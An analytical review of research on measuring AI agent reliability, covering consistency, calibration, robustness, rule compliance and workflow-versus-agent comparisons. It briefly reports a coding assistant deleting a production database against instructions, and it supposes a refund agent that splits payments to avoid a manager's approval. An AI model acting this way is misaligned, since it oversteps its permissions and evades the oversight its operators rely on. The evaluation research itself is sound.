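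$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

For calibration, the tester sorts the $N$ results into bins by confidence, and $n_b$, $\bar y_b$ and $\bar c_b$ are the number of results, the success rate and the average confidence in bin $b$. For discrimination, a tie usually counts as half. Three imaginary agents, each right 70% of the time, show how the measures differ:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier-based score |
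|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Always 100% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The agent that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk decide which cases to check. The one that states 95% or 30% is less well calibrated but far more useful. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier-based score in their overall figure for predictability, because it reflects both calibration and how well the agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

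The Brier-based score also depends on accuracy, so an agent that fails less often can score higher without getting better at predicting its failures. An agent that always states its own average success rate scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.95 if it is 95%. If an agent always claims certainty, its calibration and Brier-based scores both equal its accuracy.

A low confidence figure may also come too late, because the agent gives it after the run, when the refund agent, for example, has already paid.

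#### Safety and the overall score

Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. For harm severity, each task with a violation gets the weight of its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average of these weights. The two combine into

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

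The score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks. Few companies would consider one deleted database equivalent to four misnamed folders, so a tester should read the severe cases individually.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging would hide rare disasters. If safety were an equally weighted fourth part, a fall in the safety score from 1.00 to 0.96 would lower the overall score by only 0.01. The researchers recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

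### How the experiments worked

The researchers used two benchmarks. One consisted of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. The other was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that have short factual answers but require web browsing, reading files or running code. The τ-bench harness let the model call the airline's tools, and the GAIA harness was a ReAct-style loop.

Each agent did each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, don't allow this and ran at their default settings. Their runs therefore include sampling variation that the other models' runs mostly lack, so comparing the two groups' consistency is somewhat unfair.

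GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request, imitating the way people type, with abbreviations, fragments and small mistakes. To test environment robustness, the harness changed the format of data without changing its meaning, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" for a departure time. To test fault robustness, it gave every tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests. GPT-4o also judged from the records of the runs whether the agent had broken any rules.

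For the final version, the group fixed several problems in the GAIA harness. According to Princeton HAL, an agent could find the correct answers in a file on its own computer or on websites that host copies of the test. Agents also failed every task with an Excel file because software was missing, and the outcome measure would have counted those failures as perfect consistency.

The dashboard still has the same 15 models as the paper. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026. The group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.

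### What improved and what did not

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Two pages of Princeton University's dashboard, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show that the measures changed unevenly between these two models, which were released about four months apart.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
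| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points while outcome consistency barely changed. With 26 tasks, the difference in consistency is too small to be meaningful, since one task dropping from five successes to three would lower the average by 0.037. GPT-5.2 was already quite consistent, but much of that consistency came from failing the same tasks every time.

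GPT-5.5 does much worse on GAIA than on τ-bench. Its accuracy is 62.8% and its consistency 0.61 on GAIA, compared with 79.5% and 0.84 on τ-bench, according to *Agent*, the model's summary page on Princeton University's dashboard. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows an agent few valid sequences of actions, whereas GAIA has it use the open web, where it can go wrong in more ways. They add that the difficulty of the questions or the testing method may also explain the gap. Whatever the reason, a model's good score on customer service is weak evidence of how it will do as a research assistant.

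#### Similar actions in a different order

Across the models, scores for action mix were clearly higher than for action order. The agents tended to use the same tools from run to run but in a different sequence. The order matters little when an agent only looks things up, but a great deal if it sometimes pays before checking the policy.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. That may be right, but a weak model can also score well on consistency by failing every time. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 16.7% of the time, yet it has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80.

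Some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions than on the easy ones, probably because they nearly always failed the hardest ones. Costs became less predictable on hard questions, where the Gemini and Claude models in particular took many more actions.

#### Rewording and broken tools

Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats, but their response to rewording varied much more. Prompt robustness on the dashboard ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, while eight of the 15 agents have a perfect score for fault robustness. Rewording did more harm on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different web search.

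Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents handle technical failures better than a change of wording. The design of the fault test probably explains part of this. The software that injects a fault also retries the failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. About one fault in ten reaches the agent, which amounts to 2% of all calls. An agent that makes ten calls would see one in only about a fifth of its runs, so the test measures the software's retries as much as the agent's ability to recover.

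*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a smaller benchmark, passes error messages straight to the agent, which has to recover by itself. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two runs under each condition. When tools failed, the ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Agents built on Reflexion, a more elaborate design in which the model also criticises its failed attempts, recovered from 35 of 52. The agents handled timeouts well but sometimes gave up when a tool returned an error for too many requests.

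Rewording also lowered these agents' success rates. With Gemini, the rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta rephrased the requests, added irrelevant details and included corrections. A program checked the final state, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The benchmark also varies rewording and faults together, which the Princeton study doesn't do. But the sample is far too small for some of Gupta's conclusions. He finds that ReAct is more robust than Reflexion, but under rewording their success rates were 90.0% and 86.3%, a difference of three runs out of 80.

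#### Confidence

Calibration improved in recent models, especially Claude. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly underconfident on GAIA, but nearly all the agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench.

Some of the improvement is just higher accuracy. The most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 80.0% of the time. Its calibration score is 0.80, its Brier-based score 0.81 and its discrimination 0.54. An agent with the same accuracy would get almost exactly these scores by claiming complete certainty every time. GPT-5.5 did better than that on τ-bench, but its Brier-based score of 0.844 is only slightly above the 0.837 it would have got by always stating its average success rate.

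Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The researchers also tested what would happen if an agent declined the cases it was least sure of. For most models on τ-bench, this was no better than declining cases at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a small gain. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an agent to handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person.

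Mislabelled tasks can make an agent seem more overconfident than it is. If an agent correctly solves a task and says so, but the answer key is wrong, the test records a confident failure. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* gives the model an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration score of 0.68 on all 50 original airline tasks. On the 26 clean tasks, these rise to 67.7% and 0.81. Removing the bad tasks improved predictability and safety for almost all agents, while consistency and robustness rose for some and fell for others.

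#### Broken rules

The newest models broke fewer rules than the older ones, and most violations were minor. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Even GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in about 6% of the tasks, which would be too often for an agent that pays customers without review.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have revealed the weaknesses behind several known incidents. In one, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Their claim is plausible, since a test of rule-breaking might well have revealed that weakness. But they worked backwards from the incidents and did not test the products involved, so they haven't shown that the scores would have predicted these failures.

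### Does capability bring reliability?

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter, because one may fail on a known set of tasks while the other fails unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues accept that there would be little point in measuring reliability separately if agents always succeeded, since such agents would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim certainty. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder tests.

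In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say they think an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision would need an accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped being an issue. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

The Princeton study's dashboard shows a stronger link between accuracy and reliability than the researchers acknowledge. The six most accurate agents are also the six with the highest overall reliability, and the four most accurate have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. Part of this link is unavoidable, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on average can't have an outcome consistency below 0.81, however erratic it is. But a company choosing among these 15 agents by accuracy alone would still have ended up with a relatively reliable one.

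The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends heavily on the scales. Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent still scores 0.69 on reliability because it usually fails the same way and because rewording and faults hardly reduce its already low accuracy. Such a high starting score leaves less room to rise, so improvement in reliability will look slow.

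The blog post also concedes that agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. Its authors don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

More capable models seem to be more reliable in some ways, but not in all. The individual measures, especially discrimination, provide the best argument for separate tests. Newer models answer far more GAIA questions correctly than older ones, but they are no better at telling which of their answers are wrong.

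### Weights, harness and judge

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that can reach its goal by several routes may cope better when one of them is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their purpose. For an agent that decides refunds, it makes sense to keep outcome consistency and to measure trajectory consistency only where the order of steps matters.

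Reweighting is harder than it sounds, however. A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on unpublished papers, complains that the study gives no guidance on choosing weights, and asks whether some of the twelve measures overlap, which would make the overall score count the same quality twice. They do overlap somewhat, because accuracy affects both outcome consistency and the Brier-based score. Rabanser and colleagues say they fixed their list of measures before running the experiments, so they did not pick them to suit the result.

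The study used one harness per benchmark, so its scores describe each model in a particular harness, and a different one could change the results considerably. According to a note on *HAL*, the Princeton University group's general leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on another test, CORE-Bench, with a harness that uses Claude Code than with the one the group had used, though corrected grading accounted for part of the gain. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

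The safety scores also depend on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to spot violations and rate their severity. As the PREreview reviewer points out, such a judge needs to be reliable itself, and the study doesn't establish that it is. The conversion of its ratings into scores is also questionable. GPT-4o's instructions class exposure of personal data as high severity, rated 6 to 8 out of 10, but the final score treats that range as medium and gives it half the maximum weight. Rabanser and colleagues want to add safety measures that people have checked or that need no judge. Much of a refund agent's behavior is easy to check without a judge, because a program can compare every payment with the policy.

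## Consistent but wrong: 8,000 runs of a question-answering agent

An agent can get a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time, as some agents did in the Princeton study. Mehta (2026), who works at the data company Snowflake, looked for this pattern question by question in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*. Mehta ran a simple agent 8,000 times and compared how consistently it behaved with how often it was right. Consistent behaviour usually went with right answers, but the most accurate model was also consistent in most of its errors.

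### Ten runs of every question

The agent was a ReAct loop with three tools, for searching article titles by keyword, opening an article and submitting an answer. The questions came from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. For example, the agent might have to find out who directed a film and then where that person was born. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two relevant and eight included as distractors.

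Mehta asked each of four models 200 questions ten times, at a temperature of 0.7. A program marked an answer right if it contained the expected answer, or if the expected answer contained it.

| Model | Correct | Different action sequences in ten runs | Correct with at most two sequences | Correct with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
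| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |

All four models were right much more often on the questions where they behaved consistently. The gap was 18 percentage points for Llama and 45 for Gemini.

The repeated runs also show that a single run of each question is an unreliable basis for ranking models. Mehta drew one run per question for each model, ranked the models on those runs and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of the draws, the order differed from the order over all ten runs, because Claude and GPT-5 are only 1.9 points apart and Llama and Gemini only 1.5. The ten-run order is also uncertain, since a different set of 200 questions could easily move a model's score by two points.

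### Difficulty and marking errors

Hard questions might make an agent both erratic and wrong, which could explain the whole link between consistency and accuracy. To test this, Mehta sorted the questions by how often the four models answered them correctly. On the 132 easy questions, consistent behaviour still went with higher accuracy for Gemini (by 16.5 points), Llama (11.2) and GPT-5 (6.8), but not for Claude, which got over 90% of them right whether or not it behaved consistently. These gaps are much smaller than those across all questions, so difficulty accounts for a large part of the link. This method may slightly overstate the effect of difficulty, because each model's own mistakes count towards how difficult a question is rated.

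The pattern seemed to reverse on the 36 hardest questions, where Claude, Llama and Gemini did slightly worse when they were consistent. In 61 cases a model behaved consistently on a hard question, and in 52 of them the program marked its usual answer wrong. Some of those answers were right. The program rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the key had "Pasek & Paul", and "Kelly Osbourne" because the key had "Kelly Lee Osbourne".

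One person reviewed the 52 cases and judged about 30% of them to be right answers in a different form, which leaves about 36 in which a model kept giving the same wrong answer. Under a more lenient scoring method that counts shared words, consistent behaviour was associated with higher accuracy on hard questions too, by 9 to 16 points.

### Errors that repeat

Mehta counts a question as consistently wrong if the agent took at most two action sequences in its ten runs and its most common answer was wrong. By this definition, 61% of Claude's errors were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's. The study's other figures imply about 46% for GPT-5 and 32% for Gemini.

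Consistent behaviour is at least as good a sign of a correct answer in Claude as in Llama. Claude behaved consistently on 155 of the 200 questions and Llama on only 61, and when they did, Claude was right slightly more often. Claude makes few erratic errors, so most of its errors are consistent ones. A company that relies on erratic behaviour to reveal mistakes would therefore miss most of Claude's.

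Making an agent more repeatable doesn't remove these errors. In a small test with 20 questions and five runs of each, Mehta lowered the temperature from 0.7 to zero. Claude and Gemini then took the same path every time, but Claude's accuracy stayed at 85% and Gemini's at 75%.

Models that reason at length may be especially prone to repeating an error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The study did not test agents with tools. If agents behave the same way, agreement between runs will become a weaker sign of correctness as developers move to reasoning models.

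Repeated failures also appear in agents that change things. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five models, most of them small, on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. They ran each task once at temperature zero and three more times at 0.7, and used a separate language model to judge whether two runs had reached the same result. It judged the results to be the same in 95% of the pairs where both runs succeeded and in 40% of the pairs where both failed. Failures therefore varied more than successes, but two failed runs still often reached the same result.

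Each model attempted 278 tasks, giving 1,390 combinations of model and task. The agent failed all four runs in 502 of these and succeeded in only some runs in 597. The average agreement was 0.40 in both groups. High agreement could identify the tasks an agent always solved, but agreement could not distinguish the tasks it sometimes solved from those it never solved.

The worst case was Qwen2.5-7B on the airline tasks. It failed every run on 31 of the 50 tasks and succeeded in every run on only one. On several measures its failures were more consistent than its successes, so trusting the runs that agreed would have meant trusting failures. This comparison included only ten successful runs, so the exact figures are unreliable.

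### Voting or declining to answer

Repeated runs can help in service as well as in testing. One method is to take a majority vote, and another is to answer only when all the runs agree. For three runs per question, Mehta found:

| Model | Gain from voting | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.7 points | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5 points | 88.1% | 55.2% |
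| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.0 points | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.1 points | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting helps only on some questions. Suppose an agent gets a question right with probability $p$ in each run, and its wrong answers are always the same. The majority of three runs is then right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

Voting raises the chance of a right answer to about 0.90 if $p$ is 0.8, lowers it to about 0.10 if $p$ is 0.2, and doesn't change it if the agent is always right or always wrong. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives the general result that extra samples help when the agent is right more than half the time, but otherwise make the wrong answer look more certain.

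Claude's results fit this explanation. It answered most questions consistently, so voting could change few of its answers. Llama's answers varied more, and it gained more from voting, up to 4.4 points with ten runs.

Mehta contrasts these gains with the 5 to 17 points that earlier researchers gained from voting among answers produced without tools. Mehta attributes the difference to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person, which put an agent on a wrong path that later steps don't correct. This is plausible, but the earlier work used different models and questions. A fair test would give the same models the same questions with and without tools.

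Declining to answer works better because it only requires noticing that the runs disagree, not finding the right answer. But it also discards many correct answers. Out of 100 questions, Claude would answer about 62 and get 54 of them right. It would decline 38, of which a single run would have answered about 27 correctly. So the rule prevents 11 errors but loses 27 right answers and triples the number of runs. It also misses seven or eight errors that all three runs make, and stricter rules hardly reduce the proportion of such errors. When Claude answered only if five runs agreed, its accuracy rose to just 88.4%.

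Three matching answers are also weak evidence that a fourth would match. An agent that gives its most common answer only half the time will still give it in all three runs one time in eight. With three runs, Mehta's formal bound on the error in measured agreement is so wide that it guarantees almost nothing.

#### Why Gemini gained so little

Gemini was right 72.2% of the time in single runs and only 73.4% when three runs agreed. Mehta attributes this small gain to Gemini having many consistent errors compared with the questions it got right by varied paths, but the study's counts don't support that. Gemini was consistently wrong on 9% of the questions and usually right by varied paths on 14%. For GPT-5 the figures were 9% and 7.5%, so by that explanation GPT-5 should have been the one that gained little.

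A more likely cause is the way the test compared answers. At least two of Gemini's three answers matched on 85.4% of the questions, and 71.6% of those matching answers were right, which makes about 61 right answers per 100 questions. The majority vote got 72 per 100 right, so the other 11 must have come from the 15 or so questions on which no two answers matched. That means Gemini was right on about three quarters of those questions. If three answers to a factual question really differ, normally at most one is right, so many of the "disagreements" were probably the same answer in different words.

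The same arithmetic gives about 70% for Claude and GPT-5, so the rule probably rejected many of their good answers too. For Gemini, variation in the sequence of actions was a much better warning of wrong answers than variation in the wording. On the 122 questions where it used at most two different action sequences in ten runs, it was right 86.5% of the time.

#### Detecting an error and repairing it

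A signal that predicts an agent's failures doesn't necessarily help correct them. In *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026), a small model played a text game in which it moved objects around a house. To check each move, the harness reworded the prompt three times and counted how often the model proposed the same move. Agreement was almost always higher in successful games than in failed ones. When fewer than two of the three proposals matched the original move, the harness replaced it with a newly sampled one. The agent still succeeded in the same 33 of 90 games as before, but made more than four times as many calls to the model.

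Sethi points out that some tests of such methods can't show a statistically significant improvement. In a second experiment, a larger model got only four of 60 arithmetic problems wrong, so replacing answers could improve at most four results, but a standard significance test needed at least six improvements. The check also never replaced an answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether replacing answers works.

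### Agreement and stated confidence

Asking the agent how confident it is takes much less computation than running it several times. Mehta compared stated confidence with agreement between runs as warning signs, using 100 questions with five runs each. Both were scored on discrimination, the measure used in the Princeton study, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Agreement scored 0.65 for Claude, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama, while stated confidence scored 0.52, 0.55 and 0.48. Combining them was no better than using agreement alone.

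These scores are modestly useful. On the full set of questions, the best warning for Claude caught 64% of its errors, but three out of four alarms were false. The best one for Gemini, more than four different action sequences in ten runs, caught 54% of the errors with 28% false alarms. Mehta picked the best warning for each model after seeing the results, so the warnings would probably do a little worse on new questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right? (2026)*, a study of models answering without tools, agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but never above 0.6.

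Agreement had no such clear lead over self-assessment in tests by Bouchard and Chauhan. They used τ²-bench and BFCL-v4, a test of calling software functions over several turns. For each model and set of tasks, they took the best score for agreement between actions and the best score for self-assessment, which averaged 0.71 and 0.69 respectively.

Self-assessment was strongest on BFCL-v4, where one version scored between 0.75 and 0.85. On the airline tasks, agreement scored higher than self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B, at 0.87 against 0.43. Bouchard and Chauhan warn that using either signal as a safety gate without testing it on the specific model and task could create false assurance.

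On the airline tasks, successful runs tended to be shorter than failed ones. For three of the five models, the number of turns in a single run predicted success better than the best measure of agreement. These differences are uncertain with 50 tasks, but counting turns doesn't require extra runs, so a tester should try it before paying for more.

Agreement between runs is also harder to use when an agent acts on the world. A question-answering agent can be run three times without harm, but the refund agent could pay the customer three times. The shop would have to run it on copies of its database and payment system before letting one run take effect.

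### The same tools with different inputs

How consistent an agent appears depends on which part of its behaviour the tester compares. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending her a message. Each model did each task ten times at a temperature of 1, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The order of tool calls had an average similarity of 0.87, calculated like the Princeton study's score for action order. The inputs to the tools had an average similarity of 0.69, and the wording of the final reply almost never matched.

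A consistent tool order predicted success. When the similarity in tool order was at least 0.90, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Similarity in inputs was not significantly linked to success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in inputs is harmless.

Part of this result comes from the marking scheme. It required the agent to call every necessary tool, so an agent that sometimes left one out lost points for both consistency and correctness. It also checked only the most important inputs, using loose patterns such as whether a message went to Alice's address, so different search phrases or greetings could not affect the mark. For an agent that issues refunds, though, a different refund amount would matter a great deal.

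The link between consistency and success holds only on average, so it doesn't rule out agents that are consistently wrong, although Yagubyan argues that it does. An agent that skips the same required tool in all ten runs gets a perfect consistency score for tool order and fails every time.

The study recommends monitoring the first two tool calls once the agent is deployed and flagging any run that departs from a reference sequence, because 60% of the differences between runs began in those calls. In Mehta's experiment, however, agreement at the second step predicted a correct answer little better than chance, with scores from 0.49 to 0.60. Such a monitor would flag many unusual runs early, but it might not identify the ones that end in a wrong answer.

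### Necessary but not sufficient

The argument for requiring consistency is about what a test can predict. If outcomes vary from run to run, one good run says little about the next. The chance that a second run of a task succeeds after a first success is

$$\frac{\text{pass}^2}{\text{pass}^1}$$

This is 1 for agent A, which always solves the same six of ten tasks, and 0.6 for agent B, which solves every task 60% of the time. The tester already expected 60% before seeing agent B succeed, so the successful run adds no information.

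*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, includes a case where one run was a good guide to the result of the next. It repeated 144 attempts. Of the 91 that succeeded the first time, 85 succeeded again, and of the 53 that failed, 49 failed again. The two runs agreed 93% of the time, but in more than a third of those agreements, both runs failed.

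This argument applies much less to paths than to outcomes. Llama usually got 78% of the questions right, and it took four or more different paths on nearly half of these. A rule requiring a fixed path would have rejected those answers. Varied paths are acceptable if something checks the result and no step does harm.

Variation can even help, but only if a reliable check can pick out the good run, as with pass@k. In Mehta's results on the hardest questions, a model took four or more paths in 69 cases, and in 27 of them at least one run found the right answer. A shop answering a customer usually has no such check.

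Consistency in outcomes is also a matter of degree. A company may well accept an agent that sorts incoming mail and puts one message in fifty in the wrong folder at random, because someone can move the message. The more harm an error does, and the harder it is to undo, the more consistent the agent has to be.

A perfectly consistent agent can still fail, for example by repeating an error, as Claude did on a tenth of the questions. If the refund agent always opens the wrong order and refuses a valid claim, ten runs will give ten refusals. A tester who knows the right answer finds this mistake in a single run. Once the agent is in service, nobody has the right answer to check against, and ten matching refusals look like a well-founded decision.

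An agent can also repeat a forbidden action. If it splits every large refund to avoid asking the manager for approval, its paths and outcomes still match perfectly across runs. If the shop took its reference sequence from these runs, its monitor would flag any run in which the agent correctly asked the manager. Mehta's experiment could not reveal this failure, because the agent's tools only let it read articles and submit answers.

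Finally, an agent may act consistently only under the conditions of the test. Gemini at first took identical actions in more than 99% of Mehta's runs because the service running the model ignored the temperature unless the user also changed a second sampling setting. After Mehta changed that setting, Gemini averaged 3.2 different action sequences per question. Without the change, Gemini would have ranked as the most consistent of the four models instead of the second least consistent.

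Consistency also depends on the task. Mehta ran the same models on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and let them use any command. The standard deviation in Claude's number of steps rose from 8% of the average on HotpotQA to 18%, and Llama's rose from 22% to 69%, even though the temperature was lower in the programming test. The four models kept the same order, with Claude the most consistent and Llama the least. A ranking of models may therefore hold for a new kind of work, but their level of consistency has to be measured again.

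## Fixed workflows and agent loops on the same tasks

A company that has to measure an agent's consistency again for every new kind of work may prefer a fixed workflow, where program code determines the steps. The workflow may not get more cases right, though, and the company can only find out by running both designs on the same cases.

### Nineteen tasks with one model

In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) built both fixed workflows and agent loops for 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine, planning and customer service. They used one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, throughout and wrote a set of tools for each task. Some tools were ordinary functions. Others, which they call pseudo-tools, look like functions but pass one small part of the problem to a new model call, without the rest of the context.

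The fixed workflow was a Python program that called these tools, and the ReAct loop could call the same ones. The table gives some of the results, with costs per 100 cases.

| Task | Test cases | Workflow correct | Loop correct | Workflow cost | Loop cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (sums from financial reports) | 300 | 75% | 32% | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| MedAgentBench (jobs in patient records) | 300 | 87% | 69% | $0.64 | $0.65 |
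| US income tax | 100 | 50% | 15% | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| Airline baggage fees | 100 | 98% | 89% | $0.97 | $2.40 |
| Date Understanding | 100 | 84% | 93% | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Word problems with tables | 100 | 90% | 97% | $0.07 | $0.69 |
| τ-bench retail | 54 | 52% | 56% | $4.75 | $7.03 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | | 64% | 56% | $0.70 | $1.66 |

The fixed workflow was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks and the agent loop on the other seven. The workflow was cheaper on all 19, though it saved only a cent per 100 cases on MedAgentBench.

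Many of the gaps in accuracy are small for the number of test cases. If we treat the two sets of results as separate samples, seven of the workflow's 12 wins are by more than two standard errors. Only two of the loop's seven wins are, those on Date Understanding and the word problems, and both are barely over that threshold. FinQA and income tax together account for about half the difference between the averages. On τ-bench retail, the task closest to refund work, the loop leads by about two cases out of 54.

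Kumar and colleagues attribute the loop's results to what they call an "agentic tax". The loop costs more to run, and its tool calls often failed because the model wrote them incorrectly or passed unsuitable inputs. A programmer who writes the calls in advance can find such mistakes during development.

The comparison also favoured the workflows because people had tuned them by hand, while the agent loop ran with a default prompt generated from the task description. The researchers, most of them current or future master's students, improved the workflow designs on practice cases over about six weeks, a method they call "graduate student descent".

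In the same study, a single model call without tools averaged 47% with the default prompt and 56% with hand-written prompts, which is as good as the loop. Much of that gain came from prompts that described a procedure to follow, so a loop with better instructions might have closed a good part of the eight-point gap. But tuning a loop is slow and expensive, and the researchers admit that some poorly planned experiments cost them hundreds of dollars.

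The quality of the tools mattered too. On murder mysteries, the workflow got 68% right and the loop 62%. When a program derived new pseudo-tools from records of earlier runs, the loop reached 75%, but its cost rose to $5.24 per 100 cases, compared with $0.47 for the workflow. Elsewhere in the paper, the loop with the hand-built tools scored 57% and 48% on the same task, presumably because the set-up differed, so a six-point lead is weak evidence that either design is better.

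Sometimes neither design was the best choice. On simple questions about a table of penguins, a single model call got 93% right, the agent loop 72% and the workflow 63%, so dividing the problem into steps lowered accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also asked a strong model to write workflows, and the results showed that three of the tasks needed no language model. On trip planning, ordinary Python code solved every case, while the hand-built workflow had solved 21%. These results are a reason to check whether a task needs an agent or a workflow before comparing the two.

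### One medical portal, two rounds

The averages from Kumar and colleagues don't show whether either design would give the same result twice. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a script with an agent at downloading breast-scan reports from a laboratory's web portal for a doctor in Brazil. The script used no language model. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap model, to control a web browser. Both processed the same 69 patients in two rounds a week apart.

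Over the two rounds, the script collected all 142 reports and the agent collected 137. The script downloaded 5 wrong documents and the agent 11. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent 207. Each report cost about 3 cents with the script and 19 with the agent.

The agent missed five reports, all in the first round, so the second round alone would have shown no misses. Two rounds are too few to measure this variation well.

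The script's errors were also easier to fix. The researchers found in the logs that the script had sometimes read the wrong part of a web page, or a part that was still loading. They corrected the code and did not see the problem again. They could not explain why the agent missed five reports one week and none the next. However, the portal's layout did not change during the study, so the study did not test the agent's adaptability, which is the usual reason for choosing an agent.

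### Forcing an agent through fixed states

A developer can also start with an agent and then fix the sequence of steps it follows. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, independent researcher Saransh Dhage (2026) tried this on two synthetic tasks with two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B. In one task, the models calculated expected losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid. In the other, they classified ten clauses of a contract by keyword. Both tasks had four stages, from loading the data to writing a report.

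In the baseline, the agent called its tools freely. The first harness was effectively a fixed workflow. Its code moved each run through the four stages in order, allowed one tool at each stage, checked the output, and retried a limited number of times after a failure.

Dhage ran each combination of task and model 100 times under each condition. The reproducibility rate is the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common record.

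| Task | Model | Free agent | First harness | Harness with checked plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans | Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The first harness significantly lowered measured reproducibility on the contract task with both models, even though it fixed the order of every step. Dhage then examined each part of the records separately and found that the tools, stages and outputs matched almost perfectly. The score mostly reflected the wording of the plan that the model wrote before each run, which was also part of the record. Two otherwise identical runs counted as different if one plan said "Load Document" and the other said "load_document".

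The second version made the model write its plan as a list of stages and tools in a set format (a schema). Before the model could call a tool, code rejected any plan that did not match the permitted order. The reproducibility rate rose to between 0.98 and 1.00. Dhage reports 1.00 for all four combinations in the abstract, but the results table gives 0.98 for Qwen on the loans, where two of the 100 runs failed because the model did not call the tool.

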